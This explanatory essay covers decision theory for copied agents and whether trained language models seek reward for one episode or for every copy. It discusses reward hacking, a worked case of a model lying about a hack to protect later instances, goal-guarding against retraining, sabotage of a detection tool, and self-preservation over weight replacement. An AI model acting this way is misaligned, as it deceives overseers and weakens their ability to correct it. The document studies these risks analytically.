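Now suppose the technician offers the choice to both copies at once, so each can keep 1 or give 2 to the other. The rewards to L and R are:

| | R gives | R keeps |
|---|---|---|
| L gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| L keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Meulemans and colleagues use these same payoffs for the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. As with the robots that each had a button, the result depends on how L predicts R. Causal decision theory treats R's choice as independent of L's, which makes keeping better by 1 in every case. Evidential decision theory treats L's choice as evidence about R's. Let *p* be the probability that R is sure to make the same choice as L, and let *c* be the probability that R gives if their choices are unrelated. Then L's expected rewards are

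$$\text{give: }2p+2(1-p)c,\qquad \text{keep: }1+2(1-p)c$$

L therefore gives if *p* is more than one half. If L is certain that R will match its choice, it compares a reward of 2 for giving with 1 for keeping, though it would still take the 3 if it found a way to keep while R gave.

Linked decisions don't help in Dai's case because the other copy makes no choice. The chooser gets 0 for giving and 1 for keeping, however similar the robots are. Before the coin toss, though, both robots have to decide whether to change their goals, and the payoffs are half those above. Two robots that were sure they would make the same choice would both change their goals.

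Linked decisions can also help if the robots take turns. Suppose L chooses at one step, R at the next, and so on forever, and L is sure that R will follow the same policy. At a step when L chooses, the two policies are worth

$$\text{always give: }2\gamma+2\gamma^3+\cdots=\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma^2},\qquad \text{always keep: }1+\gamma^2+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^2}$$

Giving is better if γ is more than one half. With γ = 0.9, it is worth about 9.5, compared with 5.3 for keeping.

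### Learning that the other player is a copy

L and R know that they are copies, but the agents that Meulemans and colleagues study may have to infer this. When these agents update their beliefs, they treat their own actions as evidence, as well as their percepts.

The main results for repeated games concern agents that play forever, see each other's actions and know their own reward functions. They need two assumptions:

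- **Grain of truth:** the agent's beliefs give some probability to the universe it is really in, including its own policy.
- **Grain of uncertainty:** its beliefs give some probability to every finite history, so it can form expectations about actions that it would never take.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that under these assumptions the agents approach a *subjective embedded equilibrium*. Each agent does what is best given its beliefs, and after enough rounds those beliefs very probably predict the actual play to within any chosen margin. If all the agents also have the same beliefs, their play approaches that of an *embedded equilibrium*. In that case, each agent's policy is nearly the best one given the true universe and a shared rule about how the others' behavior would differ if it acted differently. New copies start with identical beliefs, and seeing all the same actions keeps those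 beliefs identical.

Neither theorem says that the agents will cooperate. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, they may end up cooperating or defecting forever, depending on their initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues work through an example in which γ is 0, so each agent cares only about the current round. The agents are in fact identical, but each starts with only a probability α that the other is a copy. Otherwise, it treats the other's policy as an independent draw from the same set of possibilities. Let *m<sub>k</sub>* be the prior probability that a policy would defect in the first *k* rounds against an opponent that also defects. After *k* rounds of mutual defection, the probability that the other agent is a copy is

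$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,m_k}$$

Even mutual defection is evidence of being copies, because copies always match while strangers match only by chance. The agents begin to cooperate when this probability passes one half, the same threshold as for L. For illustration, suppose *m<sub>k</sub>* starts at 1 and falls toward 0.1, closing half the remaining gap each round:

| Rounds of mutual defection | *m<sub>k</sub>* | Probability of a copy if α = 0.2 | Probability of a copy if α = 0.05 |
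|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 1 | 0.55 | 31% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.325 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 0.2125 | 54% | 20% |
| In the limit | 0.1 | Cooperation has already begun | 34% |

With α = 0.2, the agents defect three times and then cooperate forever. With α = 0.05, they defect forever even though they are copies. The threshold in this example is an α of about 0.09.

Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents that prefer simple hypotheses should start with a high α, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. Robots that remember a technician preparing to copy them would have even better reason to do so, and could cooperate from the first round.

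The guarantees are much weaker if agents see only part of what happens and have to learn what rewards their actions bring. Meulemans and colleagues prove that any set of deterministic policies can then be a subjective embedded equilibrium, if the agents have suitable beliefs. For example, L and R might each believe that giving even once would lead to disaster. They would then both keep forever and never find out that they were wrong.

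In the same setting, an agent that doesn't treat its actions as evidence can also learn to cooperate, by concluding that its action causes the other agent to do the same. This belief is false for two separate robots that choose at the same moment. It does no harm as long as the other robot always makes the same choice, and the first mismatch would refute it.

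## Whether trained models seek reward for one episode or for every copy

The charging robot is a reward maximizer because its designers wrote reward into its decision rule. Nobody writes a goal into a large language model this way. Developers first pretrain the model to predict enormous amounts of text. Then they usually teach it to play an assistant with a consistent character, and use reinforcement learning to improve it at tasks such as programming. Researchers disagree about whether this training makes a model want reward. If it does, the model could want reward for its current task or for every running copy of itself, and it would behave very differently in the two cases.

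### What training does with the reward

During reinforcement learning, many instances of a model work in parallel on the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Each instance works through an episode, such as one programming task, and a program or a person scores the result. In a simple version of the method, the training program then changes the weights θ like this:

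$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(R_i-b)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

*R<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for episode *i*, and τ<sub>*i*</sub> is everything the instance did in it. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the weights that makes τ<sub>*i*</sub> more likely. The baseline *b* is often the average reward, and η sets the size of the step. If four instances get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the update makes the actions of the first two more likely and those of the other two less likely. All four changes go into the same weights, but each reward multiplies only the gradient for its own episode.

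The charging robot received its reward as part of its percept, and each copy could read its own body's reward from memory location 512 without any description of that body. A language model has no equivalent of that memory location. It usually never sees its reward, because the number goes to the training program after the episode ends. A model that wants reward probably has to identify it by a description it has learned, much as Hibbard's agent does when it wants John Smith to be healthy. That description could fit one episode's reward or the rewards of many episodes.

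After release, most conversations bring no reward at all. A strict reward maximizer that knew this would have no reason to prefer one answer to another. What a trained model would do depends on what it takes reward to be. The AI safety researcher Alex Meinke lists several possibilities, which come apart in a conversation that nobody grades:

| What the model cares about | What it could still want |
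|---|---|
| What the grader wants | An answer that a grader would approve of |
| What will change its weights | Nothing, unless the developer might later train on the conversation |
| The number in one memory location of the training system | Access to that location |

A model of the first type might behave perfectly well, for example by asking what a good grader would reward if there were one.

Two conversations with the same model usually aren't a fork in the sense used so far, either. They share weights but no earlier conversation, so neither instance remembers being the other. A training program does create forks when it gives several instances the same prompt, because their histories match until their answers diverge.

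### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that training with reward need not produce an agent that wants reward. By Turner's test, an agent is a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting the reward.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the success, such as recognizing trash and picking it up. Later the robot learns what the button does. Turner argues that it still has no particular reason to seize the button, because training has strengthened its computations about trash and none about the button. Like a person avoiding an addictive drug, a robot that wants the trash put away even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would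 strengthen button-pressing and could lead the robot to neglect the trash.

The argument covers methods like the update above, in which reward adjusts a policy directly, but not AIXI, which has reward in its formula. Turner agrees that AIXI would take control of its reward, but doubts that real training, as it improves, produces anything like AIXI.

Turner argues that training selects equally for reward-seeking and for pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. This answers the objection that training selects for whatever gets the most reward. For example, if an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favors reaching red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but people want many other things.

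That reply works less well when reward and task success sometimes differ. Suppose a grader misjudges 5 of every 100 tasks in ways a model could predict. A model that just does the tasks gets 95 rewards, while a model that works out what the grader will accept gets 100. Real graders always make some mistakes, so training nearly always favors the second model to some degree. A model could still avoid the cases where it would learn this, or the extra reasoning could lose more reward than it gains. The objection seems to be a strong argument that training encourages models to think about the grader, but a weaker argument that they will want the reward itself, since a model that only wants to satisfy the grader also gets all 100.

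Language models also weaken part of Turner's case. The trash robot can't think about reward early in training because it has no concept of reward yet. A language model has been trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. If it thinks about reward during a successful episode, the update can strengthen those thoughts. Turner conceded this in December 2025 and now gives reward optimization a higher probability than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously. As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged a model to tamper with its reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

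Models often exploit flaws in their tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. One example is writing a program that contains the answers to the tests instead of solving the problem. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 80% with the original prompt, 70% when the prompt asked the model not to reward hack, and 95% when it asked for only the methods the task's designer probably intended, so neither request reduced hacking much. A model that hacks a test has found an unintended way to get a high score, but we can't tell from this whether it would choose the score over a finished task if it could have only one of them.

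Reading a model's reasoning doesn't settle whether it seeks reward for one episode or for every copy. "To get higher reward, I should do this" could express a final goal, a step toward some other goal, a loose way of talking about doing well, or a habit picked up from stories about AI. When researchers read the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model near the end of its reinforcement learning, a common first reaction was that it just wanted reward for the current episode. One of them later argued that nobody could tell what it wanted.

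By 2026, reward was one of several candidates for what training might teach a model to want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers models that want reward for the current episode, models that want each of their actions reinforced, and models that want to be deployed whether or not they get reward. Its earlier post *Fitness-Seekers* compares these with models that seek reward only as a means to a long-term goal. Such a model needs an extra reasoning step to check whether reward still serves its goal. If that check never changes what the model does in training, it may gradually disappear, and the model would then seek reward for its own sake.

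### What counts as an episode

An on-episode reward seeker wants reward only for its current training episode, while a beyond-episode reward seeker wants reward for everything it counts as itself, such as every instance with the same weights. Both definitions depend on where an episode ends, which is not always obvious.

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes the unit developers call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes a model to care about results. In one example, each day is an episode, and an agent chooses between taking a reward of 1 for itself and giving a reward of 10 to the next day's agent. An agent that always gives gets 10 a day after the first day, while one that always takes gets 1, so training may seem certain to teach it to give.

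It depends on the algorithm. If the update multiplies each day's action only by that day's reward, then yesterday's gift arrives whatever the agent does today. Suppose the agent chooses at random each day, independently of the day before. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid\text{take}]-\mathbb{E}[r_t\mid\text{give}]=1$$

so training strengthens taking. If the update used the sum of today's and tomorrow's rewards, giving would bring in 10 and taking would bring in 1, and training would strengthen giving. The real episode would then be at least two days long.

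Carlsmith reports that Krueger and colleagues ran this test with simple agents in 2020. Agents trained with ordinary policy gradients, the family of methods that includes the update above, learned to take. Q-learning instead keeps a running estimate of the reward that follows each action. With some settings, agents trained this way learned to give almost 90% of the time, even though they were supposed to ignore future episodes.

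A simple calculation shows how that can happen. Suppose the agent has given and taken equally often, and on any day it repeats yesterday's action with probability *s*. On days when it gives, it probably also gave yesterday, so it often receives 10. The average rewards are

$$\text{give: }10s,\qquad\text{take: }1+10(1-s)$$

Giving looks better if *s* is above 0.55, although giving today never causes today's reward. An agent that tends to repeat itself can therefore learn to cooperate with its later selves by mistake.

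Developers can also lengthen the period over which an agent seeks reward by selecting which agents to keep. If they train 1,000 game-playing agents on 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, they favor agents that sacrifice earlier games to do well in that one. Carlsmith expects this selection pressure to be weaker than the training updates in many cases.

Episode length also affects how ambitious an on-episode reward seeker could be. A model trained on ten-minute tasks has no use for a plan that produces reward next month, though such a plan might be useful to a model trained on tasks that take weeks.

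### Two readings of "my reward"

Let *R<sub>j</sub>* be the reward for episode *j*. For the instance in episode *i*, the two goals are

$$U_i=R_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad U_i=\sum_{j\in S(i)}R_j$$

where *S*(*i*) is the set of episodes that the instance counts as its own. Both contain the words "my reward" if we state them in English, and they differ only in how much "my" covers.

On-episode reward seekers are like the selfish robots L and R. Beyond-episode reward seekers that count every instance of the model are like robots that maximize the sum of both rewards. Only the on-episode seekers' goal is therefore indexical among a model's instances by the swap test.

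Wanting reward for every copy can still be an indexical goal, one that refers to the agent's own model instead of a single instance. If models from two companies each want reward for all of their own instances, they want different models to be rewarded. An impersonal goal would be reward for any model, and few of the arguments about beyond-episode reward seeking require a goal that broad.

There are several ways to draw the boundary, and they don't line up:

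| What the episodes share | A case that separates it from the others |
|---|---|
| The same weights | Every training update changes the weights, so tomorrow's instances are no longer exact copies |
| The same model name or character | A new version can keep the name and the character with different weights |
| The same conversation | One model can play three players in a single conversation, each with its own reward |
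| The same memory | Separate conversations can read and write one set of notes |
| The same reward | Two different models can take turns on a task and receive one reward |

A model that sought reward only for instances with exactly its current weights, and not for later versions, would not care about reward given after the next update. The three-player case shows that "on-episode" can also be too broad a category. If the training program updates each player's moves using only that player's reward, one conversation contains three sets of actions with different incentives.

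The scope of the goal affects how dangerous a reward seeker would be. An on-episode reward seeker gains nothing from being deployed, so it has no reason to hide its goal from testers in order to reach deployment. To seize control of its reward, it would have to act within the episode or find a way to make a deal with instances that want different things. Beyond-episode reward seekers could work toward a common goal across many conversations. They would have a reason to evade detection, and developers might find it harder to secure their cooperation with a modest amount of reward. In these respects they resemble schemers, Carlsmith's term for models that play along with training to gain power later.

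### Confessing to a reward hack

Suppose an instance exploits a flaw in a programming task. In a separate episode, the developers ask the model to report honestly how it did the task, and they give an honest report a reward of 1 and a false one 0. Exploiting the flaw earns an extra 0.5 in each of 100 later episodes, but an honest report adds a 10% chance that the developers will fix the flaw before those episodes.

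| Reward the model counts | Honest report | False report |
|---|---|---|
| This episode's | 1 | 0 |
| This episode's, plus the extra reward in 100 later episodes | 1 + 45 = 46 | 0 + 50 = 50 |

The on-episode reward seeker confesses. It doesn't care that an instance of the same model did the hacking, or that later instances will lose an easy source of reward. The beyond-episode reward seeker lies to protect those instances. It would confess if fewer than 20 later episodes were at stake. It would also confess if it was sure that the developers used reports only to set the reward and never to fix flaws, but convincing a model of that may be hard.

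Lying reduces the model's reward by 1 in the episode used for the update, so training makes lying less likely. Training could do this by shrinking the model's goal until it covers only the current episode. Or the model could keep the wide goal and learn to confess in order to protect it, a strategy researchers call goal-guarding. Suppose a false report adds a 1% chance that training will replace the model's goal, and the model expects keeping the goal to bring it 1,000 in later reward. Lying then lowers its expected reward by another 10, which is more than the 4 it gains. The model confesses, just as an on-episode reward seeker would, so developers can't tell the two apart from the report.

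### Which self training favors

Pretraining may lead a model to identify with more than a single conversation. People usually refer to an AI system by its model name and rarely write about one particular conversation with it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes pretraining as teaching a model to simulate many characters, from which later training elicits and refines one assistant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes the character the company wants and aims to give Claude a stable identity, and the same character appears in every conversation. If a model with that background starts to seek reward, it may take "me" to mean the character or the weights.

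When episodes can't affect each other, reinforcement learning doesn't correct a model for seeking reward for every copy. This beyond-episode reward seeker does best by getting as much reward as it can in each episode, just as an on-episode reward seeker does, so there is nothing for the update to correct. The same is true of a model trained to collect gold coins for ten minutes that learns to want coins for all time.

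Once episodes interact, a model that seeks reward for every copy starts to lose reward in its own episode. Coding projects often involve several instances working on the same files. If each instance is rewarded only for its own part, one that stops to help another loses reward, and training makes helping less likely. A model that seeks reward beyond its own episode might also try to influence a grader or leave hints for later instances. This takes effort away from the current task, and a monitor may penalize it. So training in which episodes interact should favor models that seek reward only for their own episode, unless a model can keep training from changing its goal.

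A forum post from 2026 weighs these pressures and gives estimates for models in the near future:

| Type of reward seeker | Estimated probability |
|---|---|
| On-episode | 55% |
| Beyond-episode, with goal-guarding | 25% |
| Beyond-episode, without goal-guarding | 20% |

The percentages are personal judgments, not measurements. They apply only if the model is one of these three types, and they don't estimate how likely a model is to want reward at all.

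The post favors the narrow self partly because goal-guarding is difficult. The model has to understand how training would change it and plan around that without wasting effort or making mistakes. Beyond-episode reward seekers also face more temptation than most schemers, because they can get some of the reward they want right away by covering for another instance. Each time they do, they risk having training change their goal. A model that secretly wants paperclips can't make any during training, so it loses nothing by waiting. The change needed is probably small, too, since the model already wants reward and only its idea of which rewards are its own has to shift. If its wide self covers only the near future, it might not even resist, because the change would take effect after the period it cares about.

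Other pressures favor models that seek reward for every copy. Developers discard models that behave badly in tests, which is more likely to eliminate a model that doesn't hide its goal. Reward seekers already pay close attention to how developers grade and monitor them, which is much of what goal-guarding requires. An on-episode reward seeker has little reason to resist slowly becoming a beyond-episode one if its reward in the current episode stays the same. After release, instances could spread the beyond-episode goal through shared notes.

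Meinke also doubts the argument that the characters a model learns in pretraining would make its goals indexical. He points out that similar reasoning could support goals about something in the real world. That seems right, because human writing includes characters who want pleasure for themselves and characters who want a cause to succeed whoever brings it about, and a model could learn either pattern.

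Meinke's other reply is that a model could learn to identify with its other instances from work that is spread over several contexts. A model may send parts of a task to sub-agents that are instances of itself, or summarize a conversation that has become too long and continue from the summary. It does better in such work if it treats the other instances' work as its own. Meinke expects current training to include substantially more work of this kind than work in which instances have opposing interests.

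Whether training a model with sub-agents widens its goal depends on how reward is assigned. If the sub-agents all receive one reward for the whole task, an on-episode reward seeker has reason to help them because their work is part of its own episode, so training doesn't have to make it care about anything beyond that task. But a model that has learned to treat its sub-agents as itself might also treat instances with separate rewards that way. If developers reward each part separately to get more precise feedback, training favors a narrower goal, even within one project. Meinke and the forum post therefore disagree mostly about how models are trained, which outsiders can't easily check.

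### What models treat as themselves

Experiments show that a model's idea of itself is easy to change. In 2026, researchers told models to identify with things such as their weights, their character or a single conversation. Changing the identity could alter a model's behavior as much as changing its goal. This is plausible for behaviors such as self-preservation, because a model that identifies with its weights may object when a developer plans to replace them, while one that identifies with the whole model family can regard the replacement as growing older.

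The researchers also tested whether assigned identities were stable by asking models to rate switching to another identity. *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* extends this test to identities that contradict themselves and finds that models can prefer to keep one even when they could switch to a coherent identity. Earlier models often failed to notice the contradictions, but GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 also showed weaker versions of the pattern. So a model's preference for keeping an identity is poor evidence that the identity is coherent.

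None of these tests gave a model a choice between reward for itself and reward for another instance. They support the idea that training could fairly easily widen or narrow what a model counts as itself, but they don't establish which it will do. Evidence from ordinary use is also mixed. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes expresses concern about a conversation ending, which suggests it partly identifies with the single instance.

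In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied language models that learned to exploit flaws in reinforcement learning tasks, which is called reward hacking. The tasks included some that Anthropic used to train its real products. The models went on to misbehave in other ways, such as pretending to share their developers' aims and sabotaging code. When one model was asked to help build a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to make the tool less effective.

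The tool would not have been used on the episode in which the model wrote it. An on-episode reward seeker therefore had nothing to gain from weakening it, and could have lost reward by doing the work badly. A beyond-episode reward seeker could have benefited, because a weaker tool might let other instances go on hacking. Meinke reads the result as mild evidence for a goal that isn't tied to one episode.

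This result is only mild evidence, because the researchers set out to produce a model that hacked, and ordinary training might not produce the same motives. The model may also have learned to play a generally hostile character, which would sabotage a safety tool without caring about anyone's reward. Even if the model wanted to protect reward hacking, it might not have done so to benefit its own instances.

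A version of the swap test could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could ask the same model to build one detector for its own later instances, another for an unrelated company's model, and a third that checks its work in the current episode. An on-episode reward seeker would have a reason to weaken only the detector that checks its current work. A beyond-episode reward seeker that counts every copy of its weights as itself would also have a reason to weaken the detector for its later instances, but not the one for the other company's model. If the model sabotaged all three equally, neither motive would explain it, and a hostile character or a wish to protect reward hacking by any model would be more likely.
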